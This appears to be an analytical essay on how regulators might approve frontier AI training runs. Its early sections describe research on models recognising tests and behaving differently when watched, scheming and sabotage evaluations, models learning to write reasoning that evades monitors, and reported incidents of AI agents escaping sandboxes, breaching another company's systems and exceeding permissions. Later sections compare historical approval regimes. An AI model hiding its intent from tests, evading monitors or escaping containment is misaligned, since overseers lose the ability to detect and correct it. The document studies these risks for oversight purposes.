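Models can now often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. It asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from, using the questions that best brought out that model's ability. Given a random record of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

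These figures probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted, since the researchers asked it directly. They also depend on the models having answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The newest OpenAI model in the set was GPT-5.4, so the results provide little direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what the models do. It also cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

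An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research supports the opposite view. Training models not to scheme reduced their covert behaviour but also made them more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, covert behaviour rose, and when they added such reasoning, it fell. The conflicting results could both be true, since what a model mentions may not reliably show what influences it.

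*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenAI and Apollo experiment and works out how this affects a safety claim. It defines the evaluation differential as a model's rate of some behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble real use. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false.

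They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential. On an equal mixture of test-like and realistic settings, a model that always behaves well in tests and always badly elsewhere scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time everywhere. Running more tests doesn't help, because the tester has to score the two settings separately and compare them.

Comparing a model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in real use is harder for a training run than for a release, because the model has not yet been used when the developer applies. The developer can measure the difference on the previous model, which employees and customers have been using, but the regulator then has to assume that the next model will change its behaviour under test by a similar amount. Some tasks arise only in tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would label a claim that rests on those "undetermined".

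A careful government test ran into most of these difficulties. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they had chances to sabotage safety research. A second AI system played the users and supplied the results of the models' actions. An automated grader flagged some apparent sabotage, but people who read a sample of the flagged records found only false alarms. The team confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

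To make their simulation realistic, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools of a commercial coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell the simulated record from a real one only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognize as tests. The possibility of a test came up in 26.5% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 version. Some of this is probably unavoidable, because an unusually high-stakes task is itself a reasonable ground for suspecting a test.

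Like the clean record of an earlier model, a result of no sabotage is weak evidence. Souly and colleagues warn that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was highly confident of not getting caught. If 80% of such models waited (an invented figure), a clean result would be only 1.25 times as likely from a safe model as from one inclined to sabotage. The test is still worth running because it would catch the other 20%, but it isn't enough for a safety case by itself.

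Sometimes tests produce no usable result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Declining seems honest, but a regulator would still have to approve or refuse the run without an assessment.

Tests can also make a safe run look dangerous. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions there have no consequences. A strict regulator would refuse to approve that model's successor because of behaviour that might never occur in real use.

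### Reading the model's reasoning

Monitors read what a model writes while it works, so they don't need a staged test. They can also be used during the training run, where they can supply evidence that wasn't available when the developer applied for approval. How much they can detect depends on whether the model's written reasoning is what produces its actions.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers can rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of the training they receive after pretraining. This favours monitoring, since a model that depends on its written steps has trouble hiding them. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites experiments in which a model trained against a monitor learned to write reasoning that evaded it, which is why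 OpenAI wants to keep its automated graders away from the reasoning.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses very hard physics questions to test whether a monitor can tell that a written argument fails even when the conclusion looks acceptable. A monitor that checks only conclusions would pass every such argument. The parallel with safety is reasonably close, because a scheming model would get past the same monitor by writing a plausible justification for a harmful step.

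Monitors that see only a model's final answers seem to do badly. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which frontier models evaded every output-based jailbreak monitor it tested. A regulator would therefore want the full reasoning, which outside testers don't always get. Souly and colleagues had it for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.

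Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

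The company then replayed the recorded activity from the July breach. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, it flagged within 15 minutes a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

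The September result is better evidence than the replay, because engineers who already know what an attack looked like can build a system that catches it. Both figures leave out false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour, whatever the models were doing, would have caught the July breach just as quickly. Neither incident involved a model that knew how the new monitor worked and tried to evade it, so these alert times may not carry over to scheming.

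OpenAI's Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get worse and models to get better at noticing when they are being trained or tested. If he is right, a monitoring result from this year's model will overstate how well the same monitor will work on next year's.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity without relying on what the model writes. It is one of the few ways to find out whether a model did well on a test because it recognised the test.

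Anthropic used a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and found signs that the model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues report these numbers and conclude that models recognise tests considerably more often than they mention doing so. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in roughly 9% of records in one of Anthropic's alignment tests, but that was a different test, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

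Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that had shown almost no misbehaviour in tests. Internal analysis found that it had often recognised the tests, and when researchers suppressed the activity associated with that recognition, misbehaviour increased. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to act differently in tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. This is stronger evidence for the method because they knew beforehand how the model behaved outside tests.

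A regulator could ask for the rate of misbehaviour in an ordinary test and the rate when the model's recognition that it is being tested is suppressed. A large gap would be a good reason to distrust the first rate. A small gap is harder to interpret, since the researchers may have suppressed that recognition only partly, or the model may use a cue they haven't found. Adjusting a model's internal activity can also change its behaviour for unrelated reasons.

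The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers rarely give outsiders. But researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will soon analyse models during training runs under an agreement with OpenAI. ITPro reports that they will publish what they find, although their main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

Apollo Research plans to test how well the different kinds of evidence fit together. According to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Those are close to the claims a safety case for training would need. Apollo has not yet reported results and has promised to list the questions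 it couldn't assess.

### Testing the barriers

Containment evidence is easier to check than the other kinds, because evaluators can establish whether a model reached something outside its sandbox without working out what it intended.

The record is poor, though. After the July breach, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone to hold highly capable models, according to IT之家, and it rebuilt its internal research systems. By mid-August, Help Net Security had described stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing. The September escape came about a month later.

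A reviewer reading a safety case in early September might reasonably have rated the rebuilt barriers highly. The escape shows that a clean record of escape tests covers only the routes the testers thought to try, though the testing may still have closed other holes.

The September incident was also a partial success. In the invented safety case, a catastrophe required the monitoring and the containment to fail together. In September the containment failed but the monitoring worked, and the model gained only limited access. A developer could fairly use this as evidence that its two defences don't always fail together. But one incident is weak support for the claim that they would both fail only 1 time in 1,000, especially since the model apparently made no attempt to disable the monitor.

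Some containment evidence depends less on how the model behaves. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if OpenAI's control room fails or is attacked, the system blocks every request to the models until the control room is working again. At the time of the report, this covered research on frontier models, and the company was extending it to the rest. Engineers can test such a feature by switching the control room off and checking that requests are blocked, and the result will be the same whether or not the model schemes. A safety case based mainly on such tests would be easier to trust than one based on the model's good behaviour, although engineers can only test the features that someone thought to build.

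### What the risk ratings had said

Developers already publish ratings of how dangerous their models are, and the incidents of summer 2026 offer a rough check on those ratings. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company had mature tests and safeguards for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It was still working out how to measure several other dangerous abilities, including acting for long periods without supervision, deliberately underperforming in tests, and undermining safeguards.

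OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels. It required safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and during development only for a model that reached Critical.

OpenAI's forecast of its models' abilities was about right. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a high risk, and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

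The rating didn't prevent this because the safeguards that a High rating required before deployment didn't yet apply to the unreleased model. The incident also depended on a willingness to get round restrictions, which was in the group of abilities without thresholds. A reader could infer from a correct rating of hacking ability that the model could break into Hugging Face, but not that it would.

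In August, OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the July breach involved a separate model and that the company was rewriting the framework. It also reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations.

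Outsiders would struggle to compare Anthropic's earlier assessments with those breaches in any detail. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues note that key sections of the risk report for its Mythos Preview model remain redacted, even though they regard that release as the most open currently available. Anthropic promises to give outside reviewers private versions, so a regulator with legal powers might be much better informed than the public. The published evidence is therefore only a rough guide to what a regulator would have.

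GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case. In OpenAI's tests it was less honest than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its permission, and the company withheld it. Exceeding permission is roughly what the agents did in July, so these tests measure something relevant. The two models are similar but scored differently, which wouldn't happen if every model recognized the tests and behaved well during them. If the July model also does well on these tests, that would be a strong reason not to rely on them, so its scores would be useful to know. According to thezvi, the withheld model wasn't one of those whose training OpenAI had halted after the September incident.

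### Why the incidents can't fix a value for b

Three or four incidents are far too few to estimate b. If a regulator had faced three runs that were certainly dangerous and refused them all, b could still be as high as 63%, with 95% confidence. If it had refused two and approved one, b could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, a range that includes both an excellent regulator and a rubber stamp. To show that b is below 0.6%, the level required in the first example when a was 60%, the regulator would have to refuse about 500 dangerous runs in a row.

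None of the summer's cases is a measurement of b. No regulator decided whether to allow any of these runs. None of the incidents ended in a catastrophe either, so calling the runs dangerous in the model's sense means guessing what the same AI systems would have done with more ability or more time.

Evidence of more incidents would help less than it might seem, because estimating a failure rate also requires knowing the number of runs. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. Even if the state proves all 80, the count doesn't show how many runs took place without an incident, or how many separate models were involved. The estimated failure rate would be about 10% if two of 20 comparable runs led to escapes, but 0.1% if two of 2,000 did.

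The known cases are also only the ones somebody noticed. A model that schemed successfully would appear in the records as a safe run, so an estimate of b based on discovered failures will be too low. Researchers can partly correct for this by planting models they have trained to misbehave and counting how many a reviewer approves, but Greenblatt's doubt about how closely such models resemble real schemers applies to this count too.

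Even a good estimate of how often a regulator approves dangerous runs would soon be out of date. If it managed to establish that it approved 2% of them in 2026, the figure would describe that year's reviewers, tests and models. By 2027, models might recognise more of the tests, and reviewers might have better tools for detecting when they do.

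## How earlier approval systems behaved

No regulator has yet approved or refused a frontier training run, so evidence on how one would behave must come from other fields. Mark and Scher model an AI regulator on the American agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. The aviation agency approved an airliner model that crashed twice within five months, and critics often accuse the nuclear agency of shutting down its industry for three decades. In Europe, approvals of genetically modified crops stopped for more than five years. Britain's defence ministry accepted a safety case for an aircraft that later caught fire in a way the case should have covered. Biologists in the 1970s fared better when they halted some of their own experiments and restarted them in stages.

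### Europe stops approving modified crops

Under a 1990 European directive, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified crop applied to one member state, which assessed the risks to health and the environment. If another state objected, the European Commission, the Union's executive, consulted its scientists and drafted a decision for the member governments to vote on. If the governments reached no decision in time, the Commission had to decide alone.

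The last approval before the halt came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling genetically modified products and tracing them through the food supply. Together they had 30 of the governments' 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block the weighted majority that an approval needed. The Commission could have broken the deadlock, but it also held back.

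Nobody repealed the law or announced a suspension. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the halt was "de facto" because no one had formally adopted it, and it applied to every application pending in August 2003. The American government complained in USTR's *Biotechnology Facts* (2006) that Europe could have decided these applications under its own rules but didn't. The Commission denied that any moratorium existed. It pointed to more than 30 approved food and feed products, some approved as recently as January 2006, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006). But approvals had restarted by then, so the total doesn't show what happened between 1999 and 2003.

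Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, attribute the halt to a political decision to approve nothing more until the member states had agreed on stricter rules. The timing supports this explanation. The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and the Commission approved Bt-11 sweet maize the next month. About five approvals a year followed. By December 2010 the Union had authorised 34 products since the dispute began, though the United States complained that it had approved none since August (WTO, 2010). Nearly all were products to import and eat. The only new crop that European farmers could grow was a starch potato, which its maker soon withdrew.

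The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's halt in approvals of genetically modified products at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO panel found a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* describes a complaint that ran from October 1998. The panel did not count the first eight months of that period, although Europe had approved nothing in them either. According to Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU*, the panel ruled against the moratorium because it kept Europe from completing individual approval procedures "without undue delay", as a trade treaty on health measures requires. IISD, a research institute, reported from the provisional ruling that the panel found undue delay for 24 products.

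Without deciding whether the crops were safe, the panel established that applications had gone unanswered for years. WTO's *European Communities* (2006) records that the panel also declined to settle whether international law contains a precautionary principle, which would let governments act against a serious danger before the science is certain.

That is encouraging for AI, because a court with no expertise in training models could do the same. But an undue-delay rule wouldn't stop a regulator from promptly refusing every application under requirements no developer could meet. The remedy was also slow. The panel reported three years after the WTO set it up, and because approvals had resumed by then, it made no recommendation about the general moratorium. If an AI developer won a similar case after three years, it would have the right to a decision on an obsolete model.

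European governments imposed an indefinite halt, in the sense used here, without refusing a single application, so a search for unreasonable refusals would have missed it. The halt was to end when a labelling law was in place, a condition that had little to do with the products, since the law would not make any company's maize safer. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would similarly end when a department has staff and rules. Europe's halt ended, as the governments had said it would, but only after five years and seven months, which is longer than the four years since ChatGPT's release.

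### American reactors and the orders that never came

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975, authorised no new power reactor between 1978 and February 2012. People who fear an indefinite halt often cite this record. By law, a company needed a construction permit and later an operating licence, each granted only after a safety review and a chance for the public to be heard. The general standard was adequate protection of public health and safety, which the commission specified in detailed rules.

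The commission approved no new reactors mainly because, for most of those years, no company applied to build one. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, the year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, and utilities had ordered plants expecting that to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to 2% or 3%. High interest rates also made the unfinished plants more expensive.

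The commission meanwhile went on licensing reactors that companies had already started. It paused for about a year after Three Mile Island, but the number of operating reactors still rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. In January 1984 one of its licensing boards refused an operating licence for the first time, to the Byron plant in Illinois, because it lacked confidence in the checks on construction quality. Byron received its licence later that year, after an appeal and further hearings. The commission granted the Shoreham plant on Long Island a full licence in 1989, but the plant, which had cost its owner more than $5 billion, never sold power commercially because the state and county wouldn't accept any evacuation plan.

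The regulator did contribute to the cost. Its rules multiplied in the 1970s, and many applied to half-built plants, so crews had to redo finished work while the owners paid interest on the loans. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost about three times their original estimates on average. It is hard to say how much of the overrun came from regulation. A 2020 study by Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" items such as the supervision of labour. It found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings, the thick shells that enclose reactors. But some of the extra supervision was meant to satisfy the regulator's quality rules, so the costs of supervision and regulation overlap.

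The record after 2007 is better evidence. Companies began to apply again, under a new procedure that combined the permit and the licence. In February 2012, about four years after the application, the commission approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia by four votes to one. By 2018 it had licensed 14 reactors this way. Companies have finished only the two at Vogtle, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. Cheap gas and flat electricity demand did more to stop the other twelve than the commission did.

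Falling demand and rising costs explain most of the gap, and the commission added to those costs. This conclusion is firmer for the years after 2007 than for the 1980s, when utilities may have decided not to apply partly because they expected trouble with the commission, which its records wouldn't show.

Demand for frontier AI has not collapsed in the same way, so a regulator would have trouble blaming the market if developers stopped applying to train models. The rule changes during construction are a more useful warning. A developer that had to rebuild its monitoring halfway through a run would pay for idle chips, much as utilities paid interest on unfinished plants. Yet Three Mile Island exposed real faults in equipment and operator training, and a regulator that had promised never to change its rules couldn't have acted on them. Mark and Scher think the nuclear requirement to build in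 accident prevention applies directly to AI, with network isolation and barriers against theft in place of emergency cooling. A regulator could require these measures more easily before a run than during one.

### Three organisations sign the Nimrod safety case

The safety approval process for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969, had most of the parts that a designer of run-by-run approval would want. Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team in the Ministry of Defence wrote the third and accepted the whole case, and a separate company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. According to the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four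 years and cost more than £400,000.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct that carried very hot air. The duct and the refuelling system were design changes made decades earlier, and the aircraft's safety case was meant to find such dangers.

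*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then had to rate the remaining hazards itself, and rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

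According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the Nimrod safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. Anyone who compared that estimate with the maintenance records could have noticed a problem. In 1988 the fleet had about 30 such leaks. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. By 2006, operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight. The engineers who mopped up the fuel could have corrected the estimate, but Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped write the case and very few people there knew it existed.

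The ministry's failure had more ordinary causes than pressure from a company seeking approval, the usual explanation for weak approvals, though BAE Systems did mislead its customer. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the 2009 review, describes a logistics organisation ordered to cut its costs by 20% in five years while two wars increased demand for the aircraft. The team's leader received little supervision, and a reorganisation had removed a tier of senior officers above him. His team also generally believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A regulator can therefore become a rubber stamp without anyone intending it, if checking is one task among many and everyone already believes the answer.

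The three signatures gave little protection because each organisation relied on the others. The holders of OpenAI's three vetoes might do the same. A dissenter who has to write a separate estimate of the risk must at least look at the file.

Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers in 2017 that safety cases remain "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short, clear and written in-house with the front-line crews, and to be renamed "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that British defence authorities later considered risk cases and rejected them, though people with the same worry still use the phrase "paper safety" for cases that only confirm what a company already believes.

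His advice to write the safety case in-house applies less well to AI developers. Air force crews knew the aircraft best and could die if the case was wrong, so they had both the knowledge and the motive to find its faults. An AI developer's engineers have the knowledge but less of the motive, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm work elsewhere.

The manual also describes a problem that the safety engineer Tim Kelly called the "apologetic safety case". Engineers finish the design before writing the case, so if they find a serious fault, they must either redesign at great expense or explain the fault away. A developer that writes its case after booking the chips and announcing the model would face the same choice. The Nimrod safety case had this problem too, since the air force had already been flying the aircraft for three decades and was using them in a war.

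### Boeing checks Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that an airliner's design meets its safety standards before the manufacturer can sell it. The law has long let the FAA delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's own engineers, who act for the agency while the company pays them. The FAA's review of Boeing's 737 MAX also concentrated on what had changed, because the plane was a new version of a type the agency had first certified in 1967.

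The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the programme, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. One of the delegated plans covered MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA staff didn't learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor, could activate repeatedly, and didn't appear in the pilots' manual.

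The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, and in March 2019 one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in the same way. The two accidents killed 346 people. The US House committee that investigated them found that the aircraft had complied with the regulations when the FAA approved it, so even extremely detailed rules had not ensured that it was safe.

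Boeing had strong reasons to keep the changes looking small. It was losing orders to a new Airbus, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees doing delegated work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had assessed it adequately.

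The FAA's response to the first MAX crash should worry anyone who hopes that a numerical risk limit will settle approval decisions. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The decision had some basis, because the fleet was still small and 15 crashes spread over several decades made one in the next few months look unlikely. But the second crash came little more than three months after the estimate. Carpenter argues that agencies protect their reputations, which would predict more caution after 189 deaths, though grounding an aircraft also means admitting that certifying it was a mistake.

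China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and most of the world followed before the FAA acted two days later. Those regulators had accepted the American certificate until then, so they had done little to check the original approval, but they were a useful check on the decision to keep flying. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, until the FAA had approved new software and pilot training.

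The 737 MAX is the closest of these cases to AI training, since Boeing held nearly all the relevant knowledge and the regulator relied on Boeing's staff. It also shows a weakness in approving each model by its differences from the last. The MAX's predecessors had an excellent record, but Boeing decided which differences were worth describing, and a change it described as minor turned out to matter most. An AI developer could likewise report 10% more compute and barely mention a new kind of reinforcement learning, perhaps honestly believing it was a minor detail.

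The two crashes came within five months of each other, and investigators recovered the flight recorders, so the regulators learned of their mistake within two years of making it. If a model from an approved training run planted a hidden flaw in a company's code, investigators might have no comparable evidence to recover.

### Biologists halt their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other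 animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

About 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could restart if the containment matched the estimated hazard, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biology, turned this into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

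The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed building with airlocks. Biological containment had three. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals and people.

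Researchers looked up their experiment in the guidelines to find which combinations of laboratory and bacterium were allowed. Random fragments of monkey DNA, for example, required either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 bacterium or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 bacterium, so a less secure laboratory could compensate by using a more weakened bacterium. The guidelines also banned six kinds of experiment outright, including work with genes for the deadliest toxins. Experts ranked the hazards by judgement and adjusted the barriers accordingly, without setting a risk limit or requiring anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

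The NIH relaxed its guidelines from the end of 1978, partly because of evidence from an experiment of the kind that had caused the alarm. Researchers led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* inside a P4 laboratory and then exposed mice to the bacteria. The modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other studies suggested that the laboratory strain survived badly in the human gut. Within a few years of the change, most experiments needed no special precautions.

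The polyoma experiment is the best precedent for what defenders of run-by-run approval propose. Regulators needed evidence that only a forbidden experiment could supply, so researchers did the experiment behind the strongest barriers available. They could also use a safe stand-in, because polyoma infects mice and not people. AI researchers have no equally reassuring stand-in, since a model capable enough to be a realistic test of scheming may be capable enough to be dangerous. A model might also behave better because it was being watched, which a bacterium would not do.

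The system had gaps, including that private companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines. In 1978 a team working with Genentech, an early biotechnology company, made human insulin in bacteria using genes it had built chemically, partly because the rules for DNA taken from human cells were much stricter. An AI developer could similarly restructure a training run to fall outside the definition of a covered run. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work, which suggests that the rules had some force among researchers despite the breach.

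Asilomar's success is also weaker evidence than it looks. Several scientists who signed the letter, including James Watson, later concluded that they had exaggerated the danger. If nearly every experiment was safe, a careful system and a rubber stamp would both have eventually approved nearly everything without a disaster. The record shows that a halt can end in steps, with new evidence at each step, but not how the NIH would have handled a dangerous experiment whose backers insisted on doing it.

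### What differed between the five

| Case | Standard | Who held the expertise | Small trials | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops | Clear in law, but governments were waiting for new rules | Companies and public scientists | Yes, in test fields | Small for the governments that blocked approval |
| Reactors | Detailed, and changing during construction | Regulator and industry | Only of components and smaller reactors | Heavy for half-built plants, light once demand fell |
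| Nimrod | A duty to deal with every hazard, which nobody enforced | Manufacturer and air crews, but the crews had no say | Decades of flying, whose records the authors neglected | High, because the air force needed the aircraft |
| 737 MAX | Very detailed, applied mainly to the changes | Mostly Boeing | Yes, in simulators and test flights | High for Boeing |
| Recombinant DNA | Matched levels of hazard and containment | Scientists at many universities | Yes, cheaply | Delayed research, with little money at stake yet |

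The outcomes line up best with who would be harmed by waiting, and how much. European ministers risked losing votes if they approved any maize and lost little if they approved none. Delay could have lost Boeing orders and deprived the air force of aircraft it needed in two wars. The biologists, unusually, imposed the delay on themselves. Hardly any company depended on the outcome, since Genentech was founded only in April 1976, after the pause began.

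Frontier AI looks much more like the two aircraft on this point, because a refusal would hurt a few rich companies and a worried government. Weak approvals are therefore the likelier failure while the present politics last. But if an incident badly frightened the public, approval could become more politically damaging than refusal, as happened in European food politics.

Expertise mattered because without it nobody could contradict the applicant. The DNA researchers worked for dozens of competing universities, and many had no stake in any particular experiment. Boeing's rivals had relevant knowledge but no part in the review. The FAA had capable engineers but assigned fewer of them to the parts it had delegated. Independent experts can also fail. QinetiQ had the skill to find the Nimrod's faults but didn't read the reports. An AI regulator would have to find expert reviewers and give them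 enough time, and outsiders could check more easily that the reviewers exist than that they have enough time.

Small trials helped only when someone was prepared to act on the results. Recombinant DNA researchers planned experiments to test their fears, and the NIH changed its rules when the results came in. Nimrod aircraft leaked fuel for decades, but this evidence never reached the people doing the safety calculations. Test flights of the 737 MAX led Boeing to strengthen MCAS without redoing the safety assessment. A rule that each training run must produce evidence for the next would therefore need to specify who reviews the evidence and what result would make them refuse the next run.

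A clear standard seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The MAX was approved under some of the most detailed safety rules in any industry, while the DNA guidelines worked well with rough categories and no numbers. But the DNA guidelines did provide a known route to permission. A biologist refused at P2 could look up what P3 required, build or borrow the laboratory, and do the work. Europe's seed companies had no such route, because nothing they could add to an application would have persuaded the five governments.

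Five cases can suggest mechanisms like these, but they can't show how often approval systems fail, because all five are famous for how they turned out. Haddon-Cave wrote his review because an aircraft had burned, and a safety case that prevents a fire rarely gets an official inquiry. The FAA certified the MAX, but it also oversaw U.S. airlines from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, which a list of scandals would leave out.

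These five cases don't show how often approval systems become halts or rubber stamps. Anyone could pick the same five whether each outcome occurred in 2 percent of systems or 40 percent. To find the real share, researchers would have to list approval systems without looking at their outcomes, including uneventful ones that nobody has written about, agree on what counts as a failure, and then count the failures.

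## How much risk a permitted run may carry

A regulator that sets a numerical risk limit must agree on an acceptable probability of disaster, which the biologists who restarted their experiments in 1976 never had to do. Its choice of limit can determine its decisions before it reads any safety case.

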